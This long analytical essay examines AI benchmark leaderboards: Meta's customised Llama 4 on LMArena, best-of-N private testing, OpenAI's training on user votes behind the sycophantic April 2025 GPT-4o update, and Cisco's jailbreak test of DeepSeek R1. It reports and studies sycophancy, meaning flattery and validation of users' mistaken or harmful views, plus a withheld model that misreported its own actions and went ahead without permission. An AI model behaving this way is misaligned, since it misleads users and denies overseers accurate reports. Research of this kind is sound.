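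Meta doesn't seem to have broken a written rule. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that LMArena did not specifically forbid customised versions and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name. But readers of the leaderboard had no way of knowing that the result did not apply to the free download. Interconnects' *Llama 4*, a commentary from the week of the launch, said Meta had slighted the developers who build on its models by not releasing the version behind its main advertised result.

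LMArena already had a style control setting, which estimates how much voters reward length and formatting and removes that effect from the scores. It should have corrected for some of the experimental Maverick's advantage, but with the setting on, that version fell only from second to fifth. The released version ranked 27 places lower still, so most of the advantage probably came from something the setting did not measure, such as tone.

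By contrast, Scout, the smaller model, initially scored too low on another ranking. Artificial Analysis had been marking some of its multiple-choice answers wrong because they began with "The best answer is". After the company accepted that wording, Scout's Intelligence Index score rose from 36 to 43, while Maverick's rose by one point.

### The tests nobody could see

At the end of April, researchers from Cohere, Stanford, Princeton and several other institutions published *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a much broader criticism of Arena. They examined about two million votes on 243 models from 42 organisations, covering January 2024 to April 2025. Cohere builds language models and competes with the companies the study criticises. The researchers disclose this and explain that they began the work after one of Cohere's models seemed to appear in too few contests.

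Arena lets companies test unreleased models under code names and leaves those models' contests out of its public data. The researchers therefore collected 5,800 contests from the website between January and March 2025, asking the code-named models who had made them. They attributed a model to a company if its answers consistently named that company. They counted 27 private models from Meta, all in the month before Llama 4 came out, and 10 from Google. Amazon also had a large number, while the start-up Reka had one and academic laboratories had none. Another 16 Meta models were on Arena's separate leaderboard for image tasks.

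These counts are approximate because models sometimes misidentify themselves. They could also be too low for companies that didn't have a major launch that spring. The version of the study presented at the NeurIPS conference later in 2025 still gives the figure of 27, but its abstract attributes it to "one provider" without naming Meta.

LMArena promised in its *Chatbot Arena Policy* that anyone could audit the leaderboard using its published data, but that data omitted the private contests, so nobody could audit them.

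### Why the best of N scores too high

Suppose a company enters *N* private models that are all exactly as good as each other, with a true score of θ. Each one receives a limited number of votes, so its measured score is θ plus a random error:

score of entry *k* = θ + e_k.

The errors average zero, and each is as likely to be positive as negative. A company that enters one model and publishes the result gets θ on average. If it enters two and publishes the higher score, that score is below θ only when both errors are negative, which happens a quarter of the time. With *N* independent entries, the chance is 1 in 2^N. For 27 entries, that is about 1 in 134 million, so the published score is almost certain to be too high even though each measurement is unbiased.

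This is the winner's curse again. The average boost is the standard error σ of each score times a multiplier c_N, which grows with the number of entries:

expected published score = θ + c_N · σ.

In the Arena results for September 2026, a model with about 2,900 votes had a margin of ±11 points, which means a standard error of about 5.6. The table uses this figure and the wider margin of about ±22 from an experiment that Cohere ran in 2025.

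| Private entries of equal quality | Multiplier c_N | Expected boost at ±11 | Expected boost at ±22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 3 points | 6 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 9 points | 17 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 11 points | 22 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 13 points | 25 points |

Most of the boost comes from the first ten entries. Going from 10 to 50 adds only another 4 points at the smaller margin.

In Cohere's experiment, researchers entered the same small model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice under different names without telling Arena. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other companies' models or versions between them. Chance often produces a gap like this, which is only about 1.1 times its standard error, but a company allowed to choose which score to publish would have chosen the higher one.

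Private entries usually differ from one another, so a lab gains more by choosing the best scorer than it would if they were identical. The researchers also entered two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models ranked between them. That gap is about 2.2 times its standard error, so voters probably preferred one version to the other. A lab that picks the higher-scoring version is then selecting partly for luck and partly for whatever Arena's voters like.

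Luck alone cannot explain the 30-place gap between the experimental and released versions of Llama 4 Maverick. In Cohere's two experiments, there was about one rival model for every four points. If models were packed about as closely higher up the leaderboard, 30 places would correspond to about 120 points, roughly ten times the gain Meta could expect from choosing the luckiest of 27 equally good entries. Voters did prefer the experimental version, but its ranking was misleading because Meta released a different one.

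### Votes as training data

Companies with models on Arena also receive the prompts that visitors type, which are useful for training. Some companies got far more of this data than others. The study estimates that OpenAI received 20.4% of it and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. Another 41 fully open-source models, whose developers publish more than the weights, together received 8.9%.

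Part of the difference is that large companies enter more models. The study's figures work out to about 1.4 times as much data per proprietary model as per open-weight model. But Arena also decided how often each model appeared. A model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of a day's contests, while Reka's maximum was 3.3%. Private entries also increased a company's share. Cohere's share of the requests rose from 5.9% with one variant to 19.4% with three. A company that serves its own model sees every request the model receives, but one whose model runs on someone else's service could ask Arena for only 20% of the data.

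Old requests are a partial preview of new ones. In January 2025, visitors repeated 7.3% of the December requests word for word.

To find out how much Arena data could help, the researchers trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model on material that was 0%, 30% or 70% Arena data, keeping everything else the same. They then compared each copy with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult requests taken from Arena, with GPT-4o as the judge. The win rate rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 42.7% with 30% and 49.9% with 70%. With 500 requests, a 26-point rise is far outside the noise. On MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, the three copies scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%, so the extra Arena data brought no improvement.

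The researchers see this as a risk of overfitting, in which a model learns the patterns of one test instead of improving generally. The experiment supports only the narrower conclusion that training on Arena requests makes a model much better at similar requests, as judged by another AI model. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions, so it doesn't measure whether the copies also became more helpful in ordinary conversations outside Arena, which most buyers would want to know.

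### Models that quietly disappear

The study also found that 205 of the 243 public models had practically stopped appearing in contests, including 80% of proprietary models and 88 to 89% of open ones. Arena's official list of retired models had 47 names, so at least 158 of the 205 were not on it.

Arena has to retire old models because visitors want to try new ones, but a retired model keeps a score based on the requests people made while it was active. Arena's scoring method assumes that if model A beats B and B beats C, then A would beat C. This assumption can fail when the contests come from different periods. In the study's language data, non-English requests rose from 23.9% of the total in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025, so a multilingual model that was retired early would probably have an outdated score.

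The researchers simulated four models on two kinds of task and changed the mix of tasks halfway through. When one model retired at that point, the four ended up in a different order than when all of them stayed. A second simulation, with seven models, produced a wrong order when some groups of models rarely faced each other. Both simulations show that retirement can distort a ranking, but they use invented win rates, so they can't show how many places on the real leaderboard were wrong. The difference between 80% and 89% is also too small to suggest that open models suffered much more than the others.

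### Arena's reply

Arena's *Our response* disputes several of these findings, but some of the disagreement is over definitions. The operators objected that open models had received 40.9% of the contests, not 8.8%. Their figure includes open-weight models such as Llama, and the study's own two categories of open models add up to a similar 38.6%.

The dispute over the size of the best-of-N effect is more important. The first version of the study simulated a 100-point gain from private testing. In *Feedback on Figure 7*, the operators showed that this number depended entirely on the researchers' assumption about how much the simulated entries varied. Using real Arena data, they estimated a boost of about 11 points for identical models after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes. Their estimate looks right, since the simple calculation above gives 13 points for about the same number of votes.

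In the study's revised simulation, which uses Arena's scoring method, testing 20 variants boosts the score by about 50 points, though one of the study's summary boxes still gives the old figure of 100 points, now for ten variants. Sampling error with 3,000 votes would account for only about 10 of the 50 points. The rest must come mainly from differences between the simulated variants, or from giving each variant fewer votes. Arena's operators see nothing wrong with selecting for real differences, because they think a benchmark should help companies find their best model. That is a fair answer if the company then releases that model and its customers want the same things as Arena's voters.

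An 11-point boost is a small difference in quality, raising a model's win rate against an equal opponent from 50% to 51.6%. But it can change a model's rank substantially. On the early September 2026 list, 11 more points would have moved the tenth-placed model up to fourth.

The operators are right that the boost also fades as a released model collects more votes. If a model has 3,000 votes from private testing, about half of the boost remains after 3,000 new votes, and about a tenth after 27,000. But the boost is largest on launch day, when journalists write about the new model.

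To deal with this, Arena announced that if more than ten models had been in private testing at once, it would mark a model's score as provisional until the model had received 2,000 votes after release. The ten-model threshold seems too high. With 2,000 votes each, the top score among ten equally good models has an expected boost of about 10 points but needs no label, while among 27 the boost is about 14. Arena also promised to mark retired models clearly and to state in its policy that every company may test several variants.

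Arena rejected the charge of favouritism, arguing that larger companies test more models because they build more. It said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. This weakens the claim that Arena reserved private testing for a few favoured companies, but it doesn't show that smaller developers knew private testing was available. The researchers say Cohere learned of the practice only when it complained in November 2024. Particle News' *LM Arena defends Chatbot Arena benchmark amid transparency concerns* adds that Google DeepMind disputed some of the study's numbers and that Arena planned to change how it samples models.

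Arena declined to publish the scores of unreleased models. The study had asked it to publish every private result permanently and to limit each company to about three private variants at a time. The operators replied that they publish a score only for the model a company releases, and that this prevents the company from simply reporting its highest result. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, objected that a company can still look at all its private scores before deciding which model to release.

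The evidence that large companies tested many private variants holds up well, as does the finding that retired models were missing from the official list. Arena itself confirmed that it had helped Meta test Llama 4, according to The Mail Archive's *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*. Access to data was also unequal, although Arena defends part of this as a way to show visitors the best models more often. The 100-point boost does not hold up. Neither does the 112% improvement from training if read as a gain on Arena itself, because ArenaHard has no human voters, as Arena rightly pointed out. Singh, Nan and colleagues still kept all four main findings in their NeurIPS slides.

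### What Meta did next

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, discussed the episode later in April in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Mark Zuckerberg*). He said it had been "relatively easy" for his team to tune a version of Maverick to top Arena, and that the released version was not tuned this way. He also said that trying too hard to do well on such benchmarks had "led us astray", because it had not produced the version that people used most or liked best in Meta's own assistant. He said Meta would in future judge its models mainly by how they did in its products.

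Playing down leaderboards was convenient for Zuckerberg while the released Maverick was in 35th place, but he may still have been right about the voters. The new target, usage and feedback in an app, also measures what people like, so a model tuned to increase it could learn to please its users in ways that aren't good for them. Nothing in the interview suggests that safety played a part in the change.

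*The rise of Yann LeCun, the 65-year-old NYU professor* (Smith, 2025) reported in November 2025 that LeCun, Meta's longtime chief AI scientist, planned to leave and start his own company. In January 2026 he gave a harsher account of the Llama 4 results, telling the Financial Times that they "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. He also said, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, that Zuckerberg lost confidence in everyone involved and sidelined the whole generative AI organisation.

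LeCun was leaving on bad terms, so his account of Zuckerberg's motives needs some caution. His claim about different models fits what Meta had itself disclosed about Arena. The leaderboard's contribution to the reorganisation is less clear, because Llama 4 had disappointed people in other ways. On a test of long stories run by Fiction.live, Maverick scored 28.1% with texts of 120,000 tokens, against 90.6% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. A weak model would probably have led to changes at Meta even if the company had never entered Arena. The ranking also embarrassed Meta, and may have led its managers and customers to believe for a few weeks that the model was better than it was.

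Sampling noise had little to do with any of this. A gap of 30 places would have survived a much larger number of votes.

### Other companies and other measures

Google also used Arena during development. Most of its ten private entries in early 2025 were Gemini models. Google had taken first place on 14 November 2024, lost it to OpenAI on 20 November and regained it a day later with another version of Gemini. The study argues that no company could develop a new model that quickly, so Google must have been testing several at once. This seems likely, but it is weaker evidence of training a model to suit Arena's voters than Meta's openly customised entry, because a company might use private tests only to choose between finished candidates.

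In a statement quoted by The Decoder, Arena's operators called it "a positive thing" if testing helps models adapt to the preferences of millions of people. Whether it is depends on how well the voters represent everyone else. The study found that Arena's users skew towards software developers and like puzzles and mathematics.

Many developers were meanwhile choosing models that Arena's voters ranked much lower. On 30 April 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 20th on Arena. That month it was the most used model on OpenRouter, a service that lets software developers switch between companies' models, with 1.21 trillion tokens. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy suggested OpenRouter's usage figures as an alternative ranking, since its customers pay for the models they choose and have reasons to choose well. Those figures are noisy too. Willison notes that one very large customer could change the order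 by switching models, and usage depends on price as well as quality. Still, the popularity of a model in 20th place suggests that Arena's ranking had limited influence on these buyers.

### Selling tests to the companies on the list

Arena began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and is now a business. In September 2025, five months after the Llama 4 launch, it introduced AI Evaluations, a paid service that gives model developers and other companies detailed analyses of how models perform with Arena's users. In January 2026 it raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion. Constantin (2026) reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that its annualised revenue had reached $100 million by June, or about $8 million a month, more than three times the December level.

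Arena does not pay the visitors who vote. Sacra's investor analysis, *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs*, compares Arena to Nielsen, which measures television audiences, and explains that labs pay based on how many contests, votes and requests they use.

This creates a conflict of interest, because Arena earns money from companies whose models it publicly ranks. Customers might expect favourable treatment, and since they pay by use rather than through long subscriptions, a dissatisfied laboratory can quickly stop spending. The pricing also gives Arena a reason to avoid strict limits on testing, because each additional private variant can bring in revenue while giving the customer another chance at a lucky score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* recommended a limit before the paid service existed, when Arena had less to lose by agreeing. However, the study criticised unequal access and contains no evidence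 that a payment ever changed a score.

Arena responds that its business depends on its independence. In an interview summarised in TBPN Digest's *LM Arena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation to become the neutral benchmark* (2026), its chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, presented neutrality as the company's main protection against competitors. This is partly convincing, because if laboratories could buy a higher rank, the rank would soon be worthless to them, and Arena would lose the visitors whose votes it sells.

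The same interview includes a weaker argument, that the large number of real votes makes it structurally difficult to overfit to Arena. More votes make a lucky score less likely, but they don't stop a company from learning what voters like, as Meta did with the experimental Maverick, and the company can learn those preferences more accurately when it has more votes to learn from.

Arena's reputation for neutrality would also be easier to check if it published more about private testing. Willison proposed a footnote beside each leading model giving the number of variants its maker tested and the scores of those it did not release. Even the number alone, combined with the vote counts Arena already publishes, would let readers estimate how much of a launch-day score might be luck.

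## OpenAI, the Arena leaderboard and sycophancy

Meta tuned a special version of its model for Arena's voters and then released a different one. OpenAI trained ChatGPT itself on the same kind of votes, so its users got whatever behavior voters favored. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made the chatbot noticeably sycophantic, meaning it flattered users or agreed with them at the expense of accuracy or their interests. That December its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff to make better use of users' feedback, and said this should, for example, put the company at the top of Arena.

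The account of Arena's role comes mainly from a Wall Street Journal article, *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, by Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025). They quote Altman's memo but rely on unnamed sources for most of the history behind it. Low (2025), in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*, reproduces the article at length.

### GPT-4o and its voters

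GPT-4o became ChatGPT's default model in May 2024 and topped Arena with record scores. According to the article in Low, ChatGPT showed users pairs of competing answers millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained the model on a distillation of their choices. Staff called the method LUPO, for "local user preference optimization". OpenAI also used similar comparisons to produce an internal measure called the win rate. Arena asks visitors to make nearly the same kind of choice, so a model that had learned to win ChatGPT's comparisons had a good chance of winning Arena's too.

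People who worked on GPT-4o told the reporters that early versions trained heavily on these signals hardly improved on internal tests of science and reasoning. When OpenAI entered one anonymously on Arena, it did far better than they had expected. A voter who wants help with an email may reasonably prefer a clearer or friendlier answer from a model that is no better at physics. But a vote for a more flattering answer counts the same as a vote for a clearer one, both on Arena and in the win rate.

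OpenAI also tracked GPT-4o's effect on the number of daily users, which it displayed on internal dashboards and celebrated in staff meetings. One person who worked on the model described the increase as a "'wow' bump". Some employees warned that overusing the signals could make the model unsafe, but engineers kept relying on them for later updates because the model was so successful with users.

### The April 2025 update

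OpenAI finished rolling out a new version of GPT-4o on 25 April 2025. Its second and more detailed post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes a model that validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April staff had recognised the problem and changed the model's system prompt. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

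The post-mortem traces the fault to reinforcement learning, the training stage in which a model writes answers, reward signals score them, and the model becomes more likely to write high-scoring ones. The update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with memory changes and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The first post-mortem, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, explained more briefly that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

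Before launch, the update did well on OpenAI's fixed sets of test questions and in an A/B test, in which a small share of users try the new version and the company compares their reactions with everyone else's. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and OpenAI had no pre-launch test that measured it. Managers launched the update despite the testers' unease because users liked it. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

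The A/B test misled OpenAI because it measured whether people liked the model, not because of sampling noise. A larger test would probably have led to the same wrong conclusion with more statistical confidence. On statistical grounds, OpenAI picked the better evidence, since pooled A/B test results are much less noisy than a few testers' impressions.

The update was live for less than a week, so it cannot account for most of the harm people have since blamed on GPT-4o. Schechner and colleagues describe users who became delusional or manic during extended use, families who sued after suicides, and a support group that has collected 250 cases, the vast majority involving ChatGPT. OpenAI had trained the earlier versions on user signals too. People still dispute how far the chatbot caused these crises. In October 2025 the company said that hundreds of thousands of its users showed possible signs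 of psychosis or mania each week, but it had more than 800 million weekly users, so many of these people would have been ill anyway.

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it advertised the model as less effusively agreeable. After many users complained that it was cold, Altman partly gave in and brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers.

### How a small bias in votes grows

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains how training on people's votes can make a model sycophantic. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, starts by fitting a reward model to people's choices between pairs of answers. Developers commonly use the same Bradley–Terry formula as Arena, which here assigns a reward *r* to each answer instead of a strength to each model. In an idealised version of the next step, training multiplies each answer's probability by e^(βr),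 then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. β represents how strongly training favours high-reward answers.

Take the simplest case, in which every answer that agrees with a mistaken user earns one reward and every answer that corrects the user earns another. If agreement earns Δ more than correction, then

new odds of agreeing = old odds × e^(βΔ).

If voters pick the agreeing answer 59% of the time, Δ is about 0.36. A model that began by agreeing half the time would then agree 59% of the time at β = 1, 86% at β = 5 and 97% at β = 10, so a mild preference among voters can become a strong one in the model. The result also depends on the starting rate. A model that began by agreeing only 1% of the time would agree about 6% of the time at β = 5.

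Real training combines several rewards. If the reward for accuracy outweighs the reward for pleasing people, the combined Δ is negative and training makes the model less sycophantic. Adding another signal that favours agreement can unintentionally make Δ positive, which fits OpenAI's account of April 2025.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favour answers that agree with the user. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first reply, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. On roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers received a higher average reward. They then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers made the result more sycophantic on the prompts where agreement was rewarded more, and less sycophantic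 on the others. Preference training therefore works against sycophancy on most of these prompts, though a model was still more sycophantic overall after full RLHF than before it.

If Arena's visitors share the bias, a model trained this way also gets a higher public score. The Arena rank is only partly independent of the internal win rate, because both come from people choosing the answer they like better. A developer who sees both go up may mistake the rank for independent confirmation of the win rate.

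### Whether voters prefer sycophantic answers

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) measured this bias in Arena's votes in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They used an AI grader to judge how far each answer agreed with a claim the user had made, and whether the claim deserved agreement. The grader matched human judgements about 92% of the time. The table shows the share of comparisons in which voters preferred the more agreeable answer minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

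| Dataset | Who chose | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to the site | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | Paid crowdworkers | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In just over half of the 12,759 Arena comparisons, the two answers were equally agreeable. When one was more agreeable, voters chose it 59% of the time. Much of this preference is harmless, because a model should agree with a user who is right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple explanation that people teach models to flatter because people generally like agreement.

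The exception is the +23.4 for invalid moral and interpersonal claims, such as a user's insistence that cruelty to a friend was justified. It is the largest Arena figure the researchers list, so it probably overstates the true gap somewhat. But they required more than 100 comparisons per category, and even with only 100 the margin of error would be about 13 points, so the gap would still be well above zero. On Arena the preference for agreement also grew with the stakes, from 7.8 points when the user's claim mattered little to 16.3 when it mattered a lot, which is when flattery does the most damage.

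Shapira and colleagues offer a possible reason. They conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the request also judges the answers, since people tend to favour what they already believe. Arena and ChatGPT's own comparisons both work this way. The Meta results fit this conjecture on moral claims, but overall the crowdworkers preferred agreement slightly more than Arena's visitors did.

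Older studies found the same modest effect. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) found that raters in Anthropic's preference data somewhat favored answers that matched the user's beliefs, but also favored truthful ones. *ELEPHANT* (2025) examined 1,404 requests for personal advice from three preference datasets. It found that the preferred answers contained more emotional validation and more indirect language than the rejected ones, but were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem.

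Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) pose a more serious challenge to the theory in *Don't Blame The Preferences*. They tested three open models at each stage of training on three measures of sycophancy. Before preference training, when the models had learned only from text and example answers, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they would be afterward. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average.

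These were small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, trained on published datasets rather than a constant stream of votes from their developers' own users. GPT-4o's sudden increase in sycophancy came with an update to the later stages of training and went away when OpenAI restored the old version. The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. In Shapira and colleagues' formula, preference training has little to amplify unless the model already sometimes agrees with mistaken users, and Yang and colleagues show where that tendency can come from.

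It is also unclear whether people want more flattery than they already get. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, had 1,500 participants make economic and social decisions, some after talking to an ordinary chatbot and some after talking to one instructed to be more sycophantic. They found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable. The ordinary chatbot was already quite sycophantic, however, and the researchers suggest that current models may be close to the amount people like best. If so, voters might push a model up to that level but no further. Users in OpenAI's A/B test did like the April update, perhaps because they reacted quickly, before the flattery became tiresome.

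Replacing the voters with AI judges would not clearly help. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that language models acting as judges favoured sycophantic answers more than human annotators did. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used AI judges to train a small model. The model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often when the judges' instructions stressed values such as supportiveness and empathy than when they played those values down.

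### The code red memo

Google's Gemini 3 took first place on Arena in November 2025. On 1 December, Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to OpenAI staff. He wrote that the company's top priority was to improve its models through "better use of user signals", and added in brackets, "for example, we should be at the top of things like LM arena".

Altman paused the video generator Sora for eight weeks to free people for this work. He also delayed work on autonomous agents and advertising, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025), and on a personal assistant, according to Tangermann's *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats*. None of these was a safety project. Executives also overruled employees who wanted to delay the next model, GPT-5.2, to improve it, but the Journal's account doesn't mention a safety objection.

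Tangermann took the memo to mean that OpenAI would pursue engagement even if its models became more sycophantic. Altman's quoted words don't go that far. According to Schechner and colleagues, he believed the company had dealt with the worst effects of training on user signals and could now get the benefits. A spokeswoman told them that OpenAI balances user feedback with expert review, several safety systems and extensive testing, so that ChatGPT can be warm without being overly agreeable. The company also said it had adjusted its training to stop feedback signals from becoming too powerful. It had promised sycophancy tests after the April failure, and GPT-5's cooler tone suggests it took the problem seriously. But outsiders can't check how OpenAI balances user feedback against other signals without knowing how much weight each has.

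Altman's memo also asked for ChatGPT to use more personalisation, which lets it draw on earlier conversations and facts about the user. This request may carry more risk than the one about Arena. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that, across 14 models, placing a matching user profile directly before a question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. OpenAI had also seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases.

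### How much the ranking contributed

The sycophantic update came seven months before the memo, so the memo cannot have caused it. If Arena influenced GPT-4o, it did so in 2024 and early 2025, when OpenAI was watching its rank closely and had seen an anonymous version do unexpectedly well. Neither post-mortem mentions Arena. OpenAI might have preferred to leave that out when explaining its own mistake, but its explanation also accounts for the update without any influence from Arena.

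OpenAI had strong reasons to train on user signals regardless of Arena. This training increased daily use, which mattered more to the company's income than its Arena rank. ChatGPT also collected millions of comparisons a day, while a leading model on Arena typically receives tens of thousands of votes in total. The ranking probably encouraged managers by showing that Arena voters liked the model too. No published evidence separates the ranking's effect from that of the usage figures, and only OpenAI's internal records could.

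Arena was also just one of several worries for OpenAI in December. Goldman (2025) describes the memo as a response to Gemini 3 and to stronger competition from Anthropic and Meta. Google's app had briefly replaced ChatGPT at the top of the app store, Anthropic had edged ahead among corporate customers, and OpenAI needed growth to pay for up to $1.4 trillion of computing commitments. OpenAI's executives had already declared a "code orange" in October to speed up ChatGPT's growth, a month before Gemini 3 took first place on Arena. OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, said in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025) that the company had used such alarms before to focus staff on a single goal.

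Altman would very likely have sent some version of this memo even if Gemini 3 had come second, so noise in the ranking is unlikely to have changed his decision, especially since the Journal describes Google's lead as large. The ranking may have had more influence on what he asked for. A company losing customers could focus on speed, reliability or accuracy, and according to Fox Business' *OpenAI’s Sam Altman issues ‘code red’ to bolster ChatGPT’s quality* he asked for the first two. But he also named Arena as a goal, which gave staff a reason to favour whatever wins votes.

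It is unknown whether the memo made ChatGPT more sycophantic. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 54 other models from eight companies and found no clear upward trend in sycophancy over time. That is mildly reassuring about the industry, but it doesn't separately compare OpenAI's models before and after December, and the experiment's questions about investments or public goods are very different from the conversations that led to the lawsuits.

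### The model OpenAI held back

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reports that the model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But it was less honest than the previous version about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to go ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

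OpenAI gave up a possible lead in the rankings by doing this. Its older GPT-6 Astra was one point behind Claude Opus 5.5 on the Intelligence Index in late October, so a more capable model might well have come first. The company was also under more commercial pressure than in 2025. eWeek's *OpenAI's Reset* (2026) puts its annualised revenue at about $40 billion in August, compared with more than $65 billion for Anthropic.

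The decision is good evidence that OpenAI doesn't always put a chance at first place above other concerns. It also fits the promise in OpenAI's second post-mortem, in May 2025, to start blocking releases over deception and other behavioural problems, even when users liked the model. At the time, OpenAI tested for deception mainly to track progress and rarely let the results stop a launch.

It is weaker evidence about sycophancy. After a summer of reports about AI agents going rogue, an agent that misreported its actions and exceeded its instructions was an obvious danger to OpenAI's business and reputation. Flattery, by contrast, can increase use for months before anyone complains. OpenAI also had tests that detected the new model's faults, whereas in April 2025 it had only a few testers' sense that something was off.

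## Cisco's 50-prompt test of DeepSeek and government bans

Safety tests can also turn into rankings. On 31 January 2025 the network company Cisco reported that R1, a new model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, had failed to block any of 50 harmful requests. Governments were starting to ban DeepSeek from official devices that week, and some news reports presented the test and the bans together. In March the state of Tennessee repeated Cisco's figure in an official assessment, alongside almost certainly incorrect figures for American models.

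DeepSeek had released R1 as an open-weight model on 20 January, and within a week its app was the most popular in the United States. According to the Tennessee AI Advisory Council's *DeepSeek AI Security Assessment* (2025), the launch cut the value of technology companies by more than $1 trillion.

### Six models and fifty requests

For a test that cost less than $50, Singer, Karbasi and colleagues, from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania, drew 50 requests at random from HarmBench, a public set of 400 that covers cybercrime, misinformation and other harmful activities. They then used software to try to get round each model's safeguards, which is known as jailbreaking. The attack success rate is the share of requests for which this worked. A rate of 100% therefore means that the software got R1 to answer all 50 requests, though R1 might have refused some of them if asked directly.

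Cisco (2025) reprinted its chart of the results in a brochure for its security product, AI Defense. The first two columns of the table come from that chart, and the other two are calculated using the number of requests.

| Model | Attack success rate | 95% interval | Chance of a gap from R1 this large if the two models were equally weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 100% | 93–100% | – |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 96% | 87–99% | 50% |
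| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 86% | 74–93% | 1.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (Google) | 64% | 50–76% | below 0.001% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 36% | 24–50% | below 0.001% |
| o1-preview (OpenAI) | 26% | 16–40% | below 0.001% |

The usual standard error formula doesn't work for R1 because it gives an error of zero at 100%. A better approach is to find the lowest true rate *p* at which 50 successes in a row would happen at least 2.5% of the time. Solving *p*^50 = 0.025 gives about 93%. The other intervals use the Wilson method, which is reliable for rates near 0% or 100%.

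R1 had the highest rate, but the test can't show that it was weaker than Llama. If every model received the same 50 requests, as the description suggests, the two models differed on only two, which Llama blocked and R1 did not. If the models were equally weak, both differences would favor the same model half the time by chance. R1 and GPT-4o differed on seven requests, and all seven would favor the same model by chance only once in 64 times. That is fairly good evidence that R1 was weaker than GPT-4o, though somewhat less strong than the 1-in-64 figure suggests, because R1 was compared with five models and a gap this large is more likely to appear by chance in one of five comparisons than in a single one.

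The gaps between R1 and the remaining three models, from 36 to 74 points, are far too large to be noise. But the test doesn't establish which model was safest, because o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet differed by only five requests, or about 1.1 standard errors if the two results are independent.

To pass the usual 95% significance test, the researchers needed at least six requests on which Llama and R1 differed, all in the same direction. If Llama really blocks 4% of these requests and R1 blocks none, they could expect six differences from about 150 requests and about 16 from the full set of 400. Running all 400 would have cost less than $400 at the original test's price per request.

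Testing more prompts wouldn't have shown how dangerous the answers were. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) compares two ways of scoring attacks on GPT-4o and a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4. By the ordinary success rate, attacks worked 60.9% of the time on GPT-4o and 40% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4. When the researchers counted only answers that could do real harm, the rates were 45.8% and 0%. A buyer who saw only the ordinary rates would think Claude Sonnet 4 was two-thirds as vulnerable as GPT-4o.

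Singer and colleagues also suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods may have damaged R1's safety. Their test can't show this, because it compared finished models that differ in many other ways. Llama, from a company with a far larger budget, did almost as badly. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), an academic study of the model, offers a simpler explanation, that R1 lacked extensive safety training. It also found some evidence that R1 was substantially less safe than DeepSeek's earlier V3, which raises the question of whether training a model to reason weakens its safeguards.

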